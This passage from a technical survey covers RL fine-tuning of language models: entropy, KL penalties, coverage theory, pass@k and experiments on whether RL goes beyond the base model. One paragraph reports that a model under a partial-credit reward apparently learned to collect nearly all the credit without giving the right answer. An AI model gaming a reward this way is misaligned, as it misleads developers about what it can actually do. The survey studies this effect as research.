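Two responses with the same reward keep their original relative probabilities, so the penalty can preserve alternatives that ordinary training would lose. It also allows large changes. With β = 0.1, the probability of a correct response relative to an incorrect one grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If only one response is correct and its initial probability is one in a million, its ideal probability is about 2%. An algorithm that never samples that response cannot learn that its probability should increase.

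R1-Zero's penalty was much weaker, with β = 0.001. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie R1-Zero to its original base model for the whole run. Cui and colleagues left the penalty out by default. When they added it, entropy stabilised but performance fell. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* also omits it, on the grounds that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful.

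More selective methods work better. In the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore tried leaving a few of these tokens out of the update (Clip-Cov) or applying a KL penalty only to them (KL-Cov). After entropy levelled off under plain GRPO, it remained more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. KL-Cov also raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

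Entropy thus falls partly because of how the developers set up training. But methods that preserve entropy still depend on the same prompts and the same model's tendencies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports that Clip-Cov slowed entropy collapse but did not always prevent it. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated, and the account concludes that entropy alone is not enough.

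### Why the model stays close to where it started

Policy-gradient training tends to keep a model close to the base model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate responses from another source. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Among versions that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with RL had usually stayed closer to the original model and kept more of its performance on unrelated tests.

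A smaller experiment, in which a network had to label images of handwritten digits, helps explain this. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. RL let the network settle on whichever correct labels it already preferred, while supervised training made it copy an arbitrary choice among them. The further the network moved from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence on the new task, the more it forgot about an earlier task, classifying clothes. A simple curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments.

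When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels as close as possible to the base model's existing output distribution, supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from the solutions it tends to find. It trains on responses the model already produces, so when several behaviours earn the same reward, the base model's output probabilities strongly influence which one training reinforces. The KL measurements cover only prompts from the new task, so a small value does not rule out a large change on other prompts.

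### Five million samples from a vast set

According to its published settings, R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Training went through the questions 1.6 times, so the model answered each one about 26 times on average. A response with a fixed probability of one in a million would have a 0.0026% chance of appearing in 26 attempts.

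The number of plausible responses is far larger. If entropy averages 0.3 nats per token (an illustrative figure), a 1,000-token response has 300 nats of entropy, so the model spreads most of its probability over roughly e³⁰⁰, or 10¹³⁰, different responses to a single prompt. This estimate already excludes nearly all possible responses as implausible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ responses of this length. R1-Zero's responses could be much longer, up to 32,768 tokens and later 65,536.

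Many of these responses differ only in wording, and most of the variation comes from a minority of tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* reports that training only on high-entropy tokens worked about as well as training on all tokens for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, and better for two larger ones. Training on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy worked markedly worse. The number of substantially different lines of reasoning must therefore be much smaller than 10¹³⁰. But even if only one response in 10¹⁰⁰ contained a new idea, each prompt would still have 10³⁰ ideas.

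The estimate falls quickly as entropy declines. A model that starts at 0.3 nats per token and loses 94% of its entropy has 0.018 left, which corresponds to about 66 million responses. A run with millions of samples could then cover a noticeable share of the model's likely responses to one prompt, but only because the model has stopped producing almost all other responses.

R1-Zero still learned from such sparse sampling. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A small, well-placed sample can be enough to do well on one reward, as it is in the games that PPO solves.

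### Guarantees that depend on where training starts

Theories of policy gradient express the effect of uneven visits through the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. In the form most relevant here, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) defines it as

max d*(s) / μ(s)

where the maximum is over states s, d*(s) is the share of visits that the optimal policy makes to s, with later steps counting for less, and μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts there. Starting in a state guarantees some visits to it, whatever the current policy does. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) cites work by Kakade and Langford from 2002 as an early example of results that depend on such ratios.

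The coefficient matters because the policy gradient is an average over visited states. Suppose 10% of the optimal policy's visits are to a state where only one in a million training episodes starts. The coefficient is then at least 100,000. If the current policy rarely reaches that state from other starting states, it can act badly there while the gradient stays close to zero. Training then appears to have converged, but the guarantee on how close the policy is to optimal is very weak.

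The coefficient is finite only if training can start in every state that the optimal policy visits. If starting states are spread evenly over S states, it is at most S. In text generation, episodes normally start only at prompts, so every partly written response has a starting probability of zero. When each token counts as an action, the coefficient is therefore infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Treating the whole response as one action removes this problem when the training prompts include the relevant ones, but the model may still be unlikely to write the right response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* that a poor base model can make the required number of reward queries exponential in the response's length.

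*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, points out that a policy giving every action some probability has some chance of visiting every reachable state. The coefficient is therefore finite if we replace μ with the policy's own visits. It can still be enormous, because a state that requires ten particular tokens, each with a probability of 1%, comes up about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

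The same work notes that *natural policy gradient*, a method that rescales each update to account for how much it changes the policy, converges at a rate that does not depend on the coefficient. This holds only without estimation or approximation error, so the algorithm must already have exact advantage values for actions it has never tried. Cui and colleagues add that developers rarely use natural policy gradient for language models because it takes too long to compute.

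Even with a perfect coefficient, the data might not be enough to distinguish two goals. The coefficient is a form of single-policy coverage because it compares training with what the optimal policy does. In the corridor, an agent can have perfect single-policy coverage without ever entering cell 2.

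## What the base model must already cover for fine-tuning to work

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually need only single-policy coverage, since they want one policy that does well under one reward. But if the base model almost never gives the responses that a good policy would give, even single-policy coverage can take an exponential number of samples. Data that cover every policy also cover the best one, so all-policy coverage takes at least as many samples.

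### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, treat fine-tuning as a contextual bandit with rewards between 0 and R and a KL penalty of strength β. If π_ref is the base model and π* is the ideal policy under this penalty, the *coverage coefficient* is

C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where the maximum is over all prompts x and responses y. This is the single-policy coverage ratio for data that come from the base model. It cannot exceed exp(R/β), because the penalty keeps the ideal policy from moving further away.

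In the earlier example of a single correct response with a probability of one in a million, β = 0.1 gave an ideal probability of 2%, so C is about 22,000. With β = 0.05, the ideal probability is 99.8% and C is about a million. The correct response is equally hard to find in both cases, but the stronger penalty at β = 0.1 lowers its ideal probability. A low C can therefore mean either that the base model is already good at the task or that the penalty keeps the target policy close to the base model.

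Foster and colleagues describe methods that only sample from the current policy as exploring passively. One of these is online DPO (direct preference optimization), which fits the policy to the differences in reward between pairs of sampled responses. They cite a proof that online DPO must, in the worst case, score at least about C responses, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller. In the example with β = 0.05, this is a million responses, about as many as one would have to draw from the base model before the correct one appeared by chance. Foster and colleagues attribute the same weakness to PPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, likewise concludes that when a program checks the answers, the main difficulty shifts from noise in the rewards to finding the rare responses that earn any.

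### Fewer rewards, but not fewer samples

Features can make the search easier here too. Foster and colleagues study *linear softmax* policies, which have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β)

where φ(x, y) is a list of d features and θ is a list of d weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the ideal policy has this form, and its θ is the list of reward weights. Learning d weights can then replace searching through all the responses.

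XPO (exploratory preference optimization), which Tengyang Xie and others proposed in 2024, uses this idea by adding a bonus that encourages informative responses to the DPO training objective. It needs about d²/ε² scored responses to come within ε of the ideal policy, whatever C is. With d = 10 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 responses instead of a million. With 4,096 features it is 1.7 billion, so the guarantee improves on passive exploration only if C is even larger.

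XPO reduces the number of responses that someone has to score, but it may still need an enormous amount of computation. Foster and colleagues count the two costs separately, measuring computation by the number of responses the algorithm samples. They prove that, if rewards are at most 1, any algorithm that scores only a small fraction of all possible responses must in the worst case sample at least about

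min(exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C)

responses. Their proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. The algorithm learns a response's features only by sampling it, and a linear softmax policy is unlikely to produce the hidden response unless θ already points in nearly the right direction. The algorithm can try different directions, whose number grows exponentially with d, or it can draw about C responses from the base model until the hidden one appears.

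Nobody knew whether XPO's objective could be optimised efficiently. Foster and colleagues show that in general it can't, assuming a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The proof turns such a problem into a fine-tuning task in which each response represents a clause and the policy parameter θ assigns true or false to each variable. Unless the assignment satisfies a large share of the clauses, the policy almost always writes an empty response that carries no information. The result applies to every algorithm that explores only with linear softmax policies, however its training loss is modified.

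Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, gets around this by exploring with policies of a different form. It works as follows:

1. Sample many pairs of responses from the base model. Ask for the rewards of a pair only if the difference between its features lies in a direction that the data collected so far cover poorly.
2. Fit a linear reward model to all the recorded rewards.
3. For a new prompt, draw responses from the base model until one passes a random test that favours high predicted rewards. Ignore the prediction wherever the data from step 1 leave it too uncertain.
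4. Ask for the reward of the accepted response, add it to the data and return to step 2.

There are only d directions to cover, so step 1 uses a limited number of rewards even if it samples billions of responses. The total number of scored responses depends on d, β and ε but not on C. The number of sampled responses grows in proportion to C, which matches the lower bound's dependence on C.

The guarantee is still far from practical. With ten features, C of one million, and β and ε both 0.05, the formulas give about 40,000 scored responses and 6 × 10¹⁷ sampled ones, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better method could reduce the number of sampled responses. The policy the algorithm returns also takes a lot of computation to run, because it draws on the order of C responses from the base model for each response it gives.

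Step 1 resembles reward-free exploration, because the algorithm selects which pairs to keep without using their rewards. Its data therefore cover the features that matter for any policy whose probabilities stay within the same factor of the base model's, including the ideal policy. With β = 0.1 and rewards of at most 1, the ideal policy for every possible reward function stays within a factor of 22,000. A strong KL penalty thus makes a limited kind of coverage feasible for every reward, because it rules out policies that differ too much from the base model. With β = 0.001, the value in R1-Zero's training, the permitted factor is about 10⁴³⁴, which rules out almost no policies.

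Even then, this covers only typical responses to typical prompts. A stricter standard would require the data to cover the features of every response to every prompt. Foster and colleagues reject that standard because they see no hope of meeting it with feasible computation.

### How often N samples contain a good response

Because the coverage coefficient is a maximum, a single difficult prompt can make it enormous. *The Coverage Principle* replaces it with the *coverage profile*

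Cov_N = P[π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N]

where π̂ is the model, π is a comparison policy that does well on the task, and y is a response from π. The profile is the share of the comparison policy's responses that the model gives at least N times less often. Lower is better, and it can only fall as N increases.

This determines the performance of *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a good response has a probability of 1/N, N draws include it about 63% of the time, and 5N draws include it more than 99% of the time. If its probability is far below 1/N, N draws will almost certainly miss it. The paper proves that a low Cov_N is sufficient, and in general necessary, for best-of-N sampling to come close to the comparison policy's reward with on the order of N draws.

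Developers usually judge pre-training by *cross-entropy*, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the text in a dataset. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence between the data distribution π and the model π̂, plus a term that does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π̂), while the coverage profile measures how often π/π̂ is extreme. The average can be low even if the ratio is extreme for some responses.

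For example, take a comparison policy that always gives the one good response. Model A gives this response with probability 1% on every prompt. Model B gives it with certainty on 90% of prompts, but only once in a trillion attempts on the rest. B has the lower KL divergence, 2.8 nats compared with 4.6 for A, and does better if the model gets one attempt. With 1,000 attempts, however, A succeeds on almost every prompt, while B still succeeds on only 90%.

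Cross-entropy also adds up over the tokens of a response, so small errors can accumulate into a large total. Using the KL divergence to choose N gives

N ≈ exp(KL/ε)

for a shortfall of ε. A divergence of 10 nats and a target of 10% would require e¹⁰⁰ samples, yet best-of-N often works with far fewer. In an experiment with graph-reasoning tasks, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the response, but the coverage profile did not depend on length. During training, the KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one for best-of-N.

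KL divergence and coverage differ most clearly on rare events. Suppose one kind of response makes up 0.1% of the data and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of the examples is of this kind, in which case a model that matches the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. This makes the KL divergence infinite but raises the coverage profile by only 0.1 percentage points. Losing these responses hardly matters for best-of-N, but it could matter for distinguishing two goals, because they could be the only responses on which the goals disagree.

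The link between coverage and success is less certain for RL fine-tuning than for best-of-N. *The Coverage Principle* cites evidence that current RL methods can fail when coverage is poor. But it cautions that it is less well understood whether methods such as GRPO need good coverage, and that the minimal conditions for RL to succeed are unknown. Unlike best-of-N, which leaves the model unchanged, RL can make a response more likely over many updates, and what it learns on one prompt can help on another.

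### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyse policy-gradient training. In their setting, a response has H tokens, the model chooses each from k options, and every prompt has only one correct response. The reward is 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The probability of each next token is proportional to exp(⟨w, φ⟩), where the features φ stay fixed and training changes only the weights w.

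They assume that the task has a *margin* γ. This means that some list of weights w* of length 1 satisfies

⟨w*, φ(correct token)⟩ ≥ ⟨w*, φ(other token)⟩ + γ

at every step and for every other token, provided that all the earlier tokens are correct. No feature vector has a length greater than 1. The same weights thus pick out the right token everywhere along the correct path, and a larger margin makes them easier to learn. The assumption does not restrict what happens after a wrong token.

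Their best algorithm first samples a response from the current model. If the response is wrong, the algorithm draws more, half of them on average from the base model and half uniformly at random, until it finds the correct response or reaches a limit. Only correct responses change the weights. On prompts where the base model gives the right answer with probability at least α, reaching an error rate of ε takes about

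(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, apart from logarithms. With α = 1%, ε = 5% and γ = 0.1, this comes to 12,000. If α is one in a million, it comes to 100 million. Being able to try the same prompt several times helps considerably. With a single attempt per prompt, the two factors multiply instead of adding, and the first example takes 200,000 queries.

A base model may be hopeless on some prompts in a set. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe this with the *likelihood quantile*, the value of α that the base model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Suppose a model gives the right answer at least 1% of the time on 95% of prompts and guesses on the other 5%. Training can bring the average error down to just above 5% with a moderate number of queries. To reduce it further, training must find correct responses that have a probability of 1/kᴴ, so the number of queries grows exponentially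 with response length.

They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this requirement if it has only the base model and a reward for the finished response. Better exploration cannot help, because an algorithm learns from a wrong response only that it is wrong. XPO and SpannerSampling need few rewards because Foster and colleagues assume that an algorithm can use features to infer the rewards of other responses, and the margin assumption does not imply this.

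Better pre-training does not remove the barrier in the worst case either. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any pre-training method can leave the model guessing on a fraction ε of prompts. With many more examples, ordinary gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches an error of about ε, so RL has little left to improve. In this construction, the model either already solves a prompt or can only guess. Real base models have partial success on many prompts, such as competition problems that they solve a tenth of the time, and outcome rewards are most useful on those prompts.

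Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu demonstrated this barrier in a small simulation. They trained a linear model on 32 types of prompt, with responses of 128 tokens and 32 options for each token. After pre-training, the model gave the correct response a probability below one in a trillion on four of the types. They then ran 4,000 policy-gradient updates with 1,024 samples each. About half a million of these samples were for the four hard types, so at the initial probabilities, the chance of at least one correct response was less than one in a million. Training with outcome rewards did not improve any of the four.

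### Rewarding each step

A *process reward* scores every step of a response instead of only the finished response. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's version, the learner can ask after each token whether everything so far is correct. It tries tokens at the first position until one passes, keeps that token, and goes on to the second position. The number of queries is then at most about

(Hk + 1/ε) / γ²

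which grows in proportion to the length of the response.

Suppose a response consists of 20 steps with 10 choices at each. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so a learner that guesses at random and gets feedback only on the finished response needs about 10²⁰ attempts. At a million attempts per second, this would take about three million years. A learner that can check each step needs about 10 attempts per step, or 200 in all. The table shows how both numbers of attempts change if the base model is better than random. The figures here and in the table leave out the margin and accuracy factors.

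| Chance of the right choice at each step | Chance that all 20 are right | Full responses needed with outcome reward | Single steps needed with process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 200 |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1 million | 40 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 22 |

Process rewards help a weak base model enormously and a strong one modestly. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time can easily learn from outcome rewards. Learning from them becomes hard when many steps in the same response are uncertain.

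A process reward also improved the average probability of a correct response on the four hard prompt types in the simulation. But Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume the step-by-step checks are always right and leave open how to learn such a checker efficiently. Other researchers have shown that a program can learn a reward model from a moderate number of scored responses, but Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu point out that a learner may still need to query that model exponentially many times to find a response it scores highly.

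Sometimes an outcome reward is enough to learn individual steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the odds against choosing a correct step shrink by at least a constant factor in each update, as long as the step keeps a fixed advantage over every alternative. In the 20-step example, suppose the model gets each of the last 19 steps right 90% of the time. A correct first step then leads to a reward 14% of the time, so training can easily detect its advantage. If the model guesses at all 19 steps instead, a correct first step leads to a reward once in 10¹⁹ attempts.

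Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm whose running time depends on coverage of single tokens, even though it receives rewards only for finished responses. If the base model gives each right choice a probability of 50%, the coverage ratio is at most 2 for a single step but about a million for a response with 20 such choices. The algorithm works backwards from the last token and returns to partial responses it has already written, much as Go-Explore returns to saved games. It requires the ideal policy to be a linear softmax at every token. In effect, the features must capture how promising each partial response is, and this can fail even if the reward is linear. Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

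Process rewards make it easier to find one good path, but they do not widen coverage much beyond it, because the search continues only from partial responses the checker has accepted. In the corridor, a checker that approves only moves towards the coin would reject the first step to the left. The agent would quickly learn to move right and never reach the goal-separating state in cell 2.

### Which conclusions carry over to real models

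Fine-tuning normally changes a language model's features, but all these analyses of training keep them fixed. Foster and colleagues mention some evidence that deep networks often behave during fine-tuning as if their features were fixed. If developers train only the last layer, a linear softmax describes the network exactly. Neither point applies to a long RL run that updates every layer. Foster and colleagues expect their lower bounds to be relevant beyond the linear case, but say that their algorithms are specialised to it.

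The lower bounds also describe the hardest tasks that meet their assumptions. Foster and colleagues' bound on sampling is limited by exp(β²d/2) when β is small and by exp(1/(2β)) when β is large. With 4,096 features, the bound is largest at β = 1/16, where both terms equal e⁸, or about 3,000 samples, which is hardly a barrier. If each of 1,000 tokens has its own 4,096 features, as in their description of whole responses, d is about four million and the bound rises to e⁸⁰, or 5 × 10³⁴. The theorem shows that the number of samples can be prohibitive, but it does not predict how many a particular training run needs. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's lower bound for outcome rewards similarly applies to tasks with a margin below 1/H, which is 0.05 in the 20-step example.

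Assuming a single correct response often makes the problem look harder than it is. A mathematics problem can have many valid solutions, and a checker that tests only the final answer accepts them all, along with any faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. If 10¹² of the 10²⁰ sequences in the example were acceptable, random guessing would succeed after about 10⁸ attempts instead of 10²⁰. For such tasks, *The Coverage Principle* therefore suggests measuring coverage of answers instead of whole responses. This weaker requirement is enough for best-of-N when only the answer matters.

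The length of a response in tokens also overstates the difficulty, because most tokens are easy to predict from the text before them. In the paper's analysis of linear models, coverage depends on the *inherent variance*, which roughly counts the tokens where the next choice is uncertain. The difficulty still grows exponentially, but with the number of uncertain choices, so a 1,000-token response with 20 such choices may be closer to the 20-step example than to a search through 1,000 independent steps.

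Even without these simplifications, finding a response by sampling takes about 1/p attempts as long as its probability p stays fixed, whether the model is linear or a transformer. The base model's probabilities therefore matter for any method that learns only from sampled outcomes.

In real training, however, learning on other responses often changes p, which can make rare correct answers likely enough to be sampled. The worst-case proofs exclude this help by making the hard prompts unrelated to the easy ones. Researchers can study how much of it occurs by comparing models before and after RL or, as in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, by changing the base model's probability of a target answer before RL begins.

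## Experiments on whether fine-tuning goes beyond the base model

Researchers can't learn much by comparing a model before and after RL on one attempt per problem, because a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will usually fail that one attempt, just as a model that can't solve it would.

These experiments measure *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. A model that gets a problem right in 2% of its responses has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the simplest explanation is that the model has become more likely to write solutions it could already write. If pass@256 rises too, the model is solving problems that it previously solved very rarely or never.

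### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for models trained with automatically checked answers. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They tested these on six benchmarks, from school problems to AIME 2024, with k up to 128 on the easier ones and 1,024 on the hardest. They also tested programming and questions about images, starting from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

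The fine-tuned models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same on programming and image questions.

Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through a GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held back for testing:

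| Updates | Pass@1, training | Pass@256, training | Pass@1, test | Pass@256, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss at k = 256 is small at first, grows with training, and depends on the algorithm. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six scored slightly above the base model.

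The fine-tuned models solved few problems that the base models missed. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its fine-tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the model solved 23 before RL and 20 after it, and only one of the 20 was a problem it hadn't solved before. For only two problems, Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the fine-tuned model's responses were under the base model, and the probabilities resembled those of the base model's more typical output.

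The loss of entropy during training explains only part of the narrowing. When the researchers raised the fine-tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the fine-tuned model still fell behind at large k. A KL penalty should in theory preserve alternatives, but with a coefficient of 0.001 it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly. Distillation, in which a model imitates the written solutions of a stronger one, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k. The stronger model's solutions could include ones that the base model would hardly ever have sampled.

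A study that stops at a small k can miss the crossover. *Table-R1* (2025) reports that RL improved pass@k on questions about tables at every k tested, but the largest k was 32.

### Changing the starting probability

Problems that a base model rarely solves differ from easy ones in many ways, so a comparison of finished models can't show that the low starting probability caused a failure. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes a more direct test, in which three versions of each model received the same RL training: the original, one first trained by supervised fine-tuning to produce a target response (SFT+), and one first trained to avoid it (SFT−).

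In one task, the target was a film quotation. It made up 20% of the training examples for SFT+, and the rest were other film quotations, included so that the model would not forget how to write anything else. During RL, a response earned a reward only if it contained the exact quotation, and extra text reduced the reward. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation in 10,000 samples.

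| Model | Original, before RL | Original, after RL | SFT+, before RL | SFT+, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Every SFT− model stayed at zero. The original Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 updates and then improved quickly.

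The other task was a single problem from AIME 2025, to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives families of 67 and 51 solutions. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The researchers made the three versions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured each with 128 samples. With a reward only for the correct final answer, SFT+ improved from 26.6% to 85.9% and the original from 3.9% to 10.2%, while SFT− did not improve.

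The starting probability clearly mattered, but it does not explain everything. Before RL, the original model solved the AIME problem slightly more often than Qwen2-7B produced the quotation, yet RL raised the AIME success rate to only 10% and the quotation rate to almost 100%. At 3.9% per attempt, the original model would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 99% of the time. Outcome rewards therefore failed to make the model solve the problem reliably, even though its pass@128 was already high before RL.

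A process reward worked much better. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution for five milestones, which were worth 0.6 points in total, with later ones worth more. A correct answer earned 1 point. With this reward, the original model reached 92.2%, often by combining partial steps into solutions unlike the one used to train SFT+. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* concludes that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. The quotation task is better evidence for this because the starting probabilities were lower. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 48.8% when the reward measured how close a response came to the quotation. But the original Qwen3-8B, which started at zero, did not learn the quotation with either reward.

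The SFT− model's attempts at the AIME problem show another weakness of partial credit. Under the process reward, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. A response could earn 0.6 by reaching all five milestones or by answering 118, which counts (0, 0) twice. The model may have learned to collect nearly all the partial credit without completing the last step. All the AIME runs used the same problem for training and testing, so they don't measure how well the learning transfers to other problems.

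### Help from a teacher and longer training

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to raise pass@256. They sampled up to 256 responses to each training problem to find problems that the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and they briefly trained the model to imitate those solutions. They then trained it with GRPO on hard problems, chosen so that the model could solve at least some of them. They ran the whole procedure three times for each of five models.

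Averaged over the five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with this curriculum and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL. The small average change for ordinary RL combines large gains and losses. It raised Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, above the curriculum's 33.3%, but lowered a Llama model from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500.

Cai and colleagues also counted individual problems. The base models failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems, and 226 of these became solvable after the curriculum. Some of the 226 might have been solved in another 256 attempts without training. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. The total number of unsolved problems, which fell from 538 to 350, does not have this bias. But the counts do not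 quite match the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, while the count is 86.

The larger uncertainty is how much RL contributed. Cai and colleagues compare the curriculum with the base model and with ordinary RL, but not with a model trained only to imitate the teacher's solutions. Since Yue and colleagues found that distillation alone can raise pass@k, the teacher's solutions may account for much of the improvement, even though there were few of them.

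*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports gains from ordinary RL, without a teacher. Some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, both in a set like the training data and in a separate benchmark. A larger number of problems stopped being solvable, so overall pass@256 fell. The same selection effect could account for some of the gains, but the result shows why a drop in overall pass@256 cannot prove that a model learned nothing new.

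Longer training might also produce new solutions. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and others, 2025) as evidence that prolonged and carefully controlled RL can extend what a model can solve. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe *ProRL*'s findings as mixed, with new patterns of reasoning but also a loss in pass@k that the *ProRL* researchers acknowledged. The *ProRL* researchers suggested that earlier experiments had kept to one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. However, the run that Yue and colleagues followed got steadily worse at k = 256 over 450 updates, so more updates alone may not be enough.

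### Combining skills the model already has

A model might be able to carry out each step of a solution but never write the full solution. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine steps it already knows, using functions that transform strings of characters. They first taught the model individual functions without showing it any combination like f(g(x)). They report that RL then taught it to combine them, and that this ability carried over to new settings. Their published data include training problems at the first two levels of composition and test problems at the eighth.

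*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) used a similar task to find out when this works. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and a response earned a reward only if every intermediate string was right. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, followed by the same 150 GRPO updates. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after RL.

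| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

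Models that had learned F and G separately could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved a combination in 64 attempts per problem. The two Qwen models then learned nothing from RL. Gemma did learn, probably because it could already solve a few combinations. Before RL, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If those were six successes in 128,000 samples, the chance of seeing none in the 9,600 test samples would be about 64%. Gemma could therefore score zero on the test and still have a small chance of success, which was enough for RL to increase.

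RL also raised success at larger k in many of these runs. After 300 examples of combinations, Qwen2.5-1.5B's pass@64 rose from 53% to 97%. The model therefore began solving problems that it had previously failed to solve within 64 attempts, though 64 is a small number of attempts compared with 256 or 1,024.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much the model must know about combining skills before RL. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on problems with three to five linked parts brought no improvement unless the earlier supervised training had included two-part examples, even though the model already had the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

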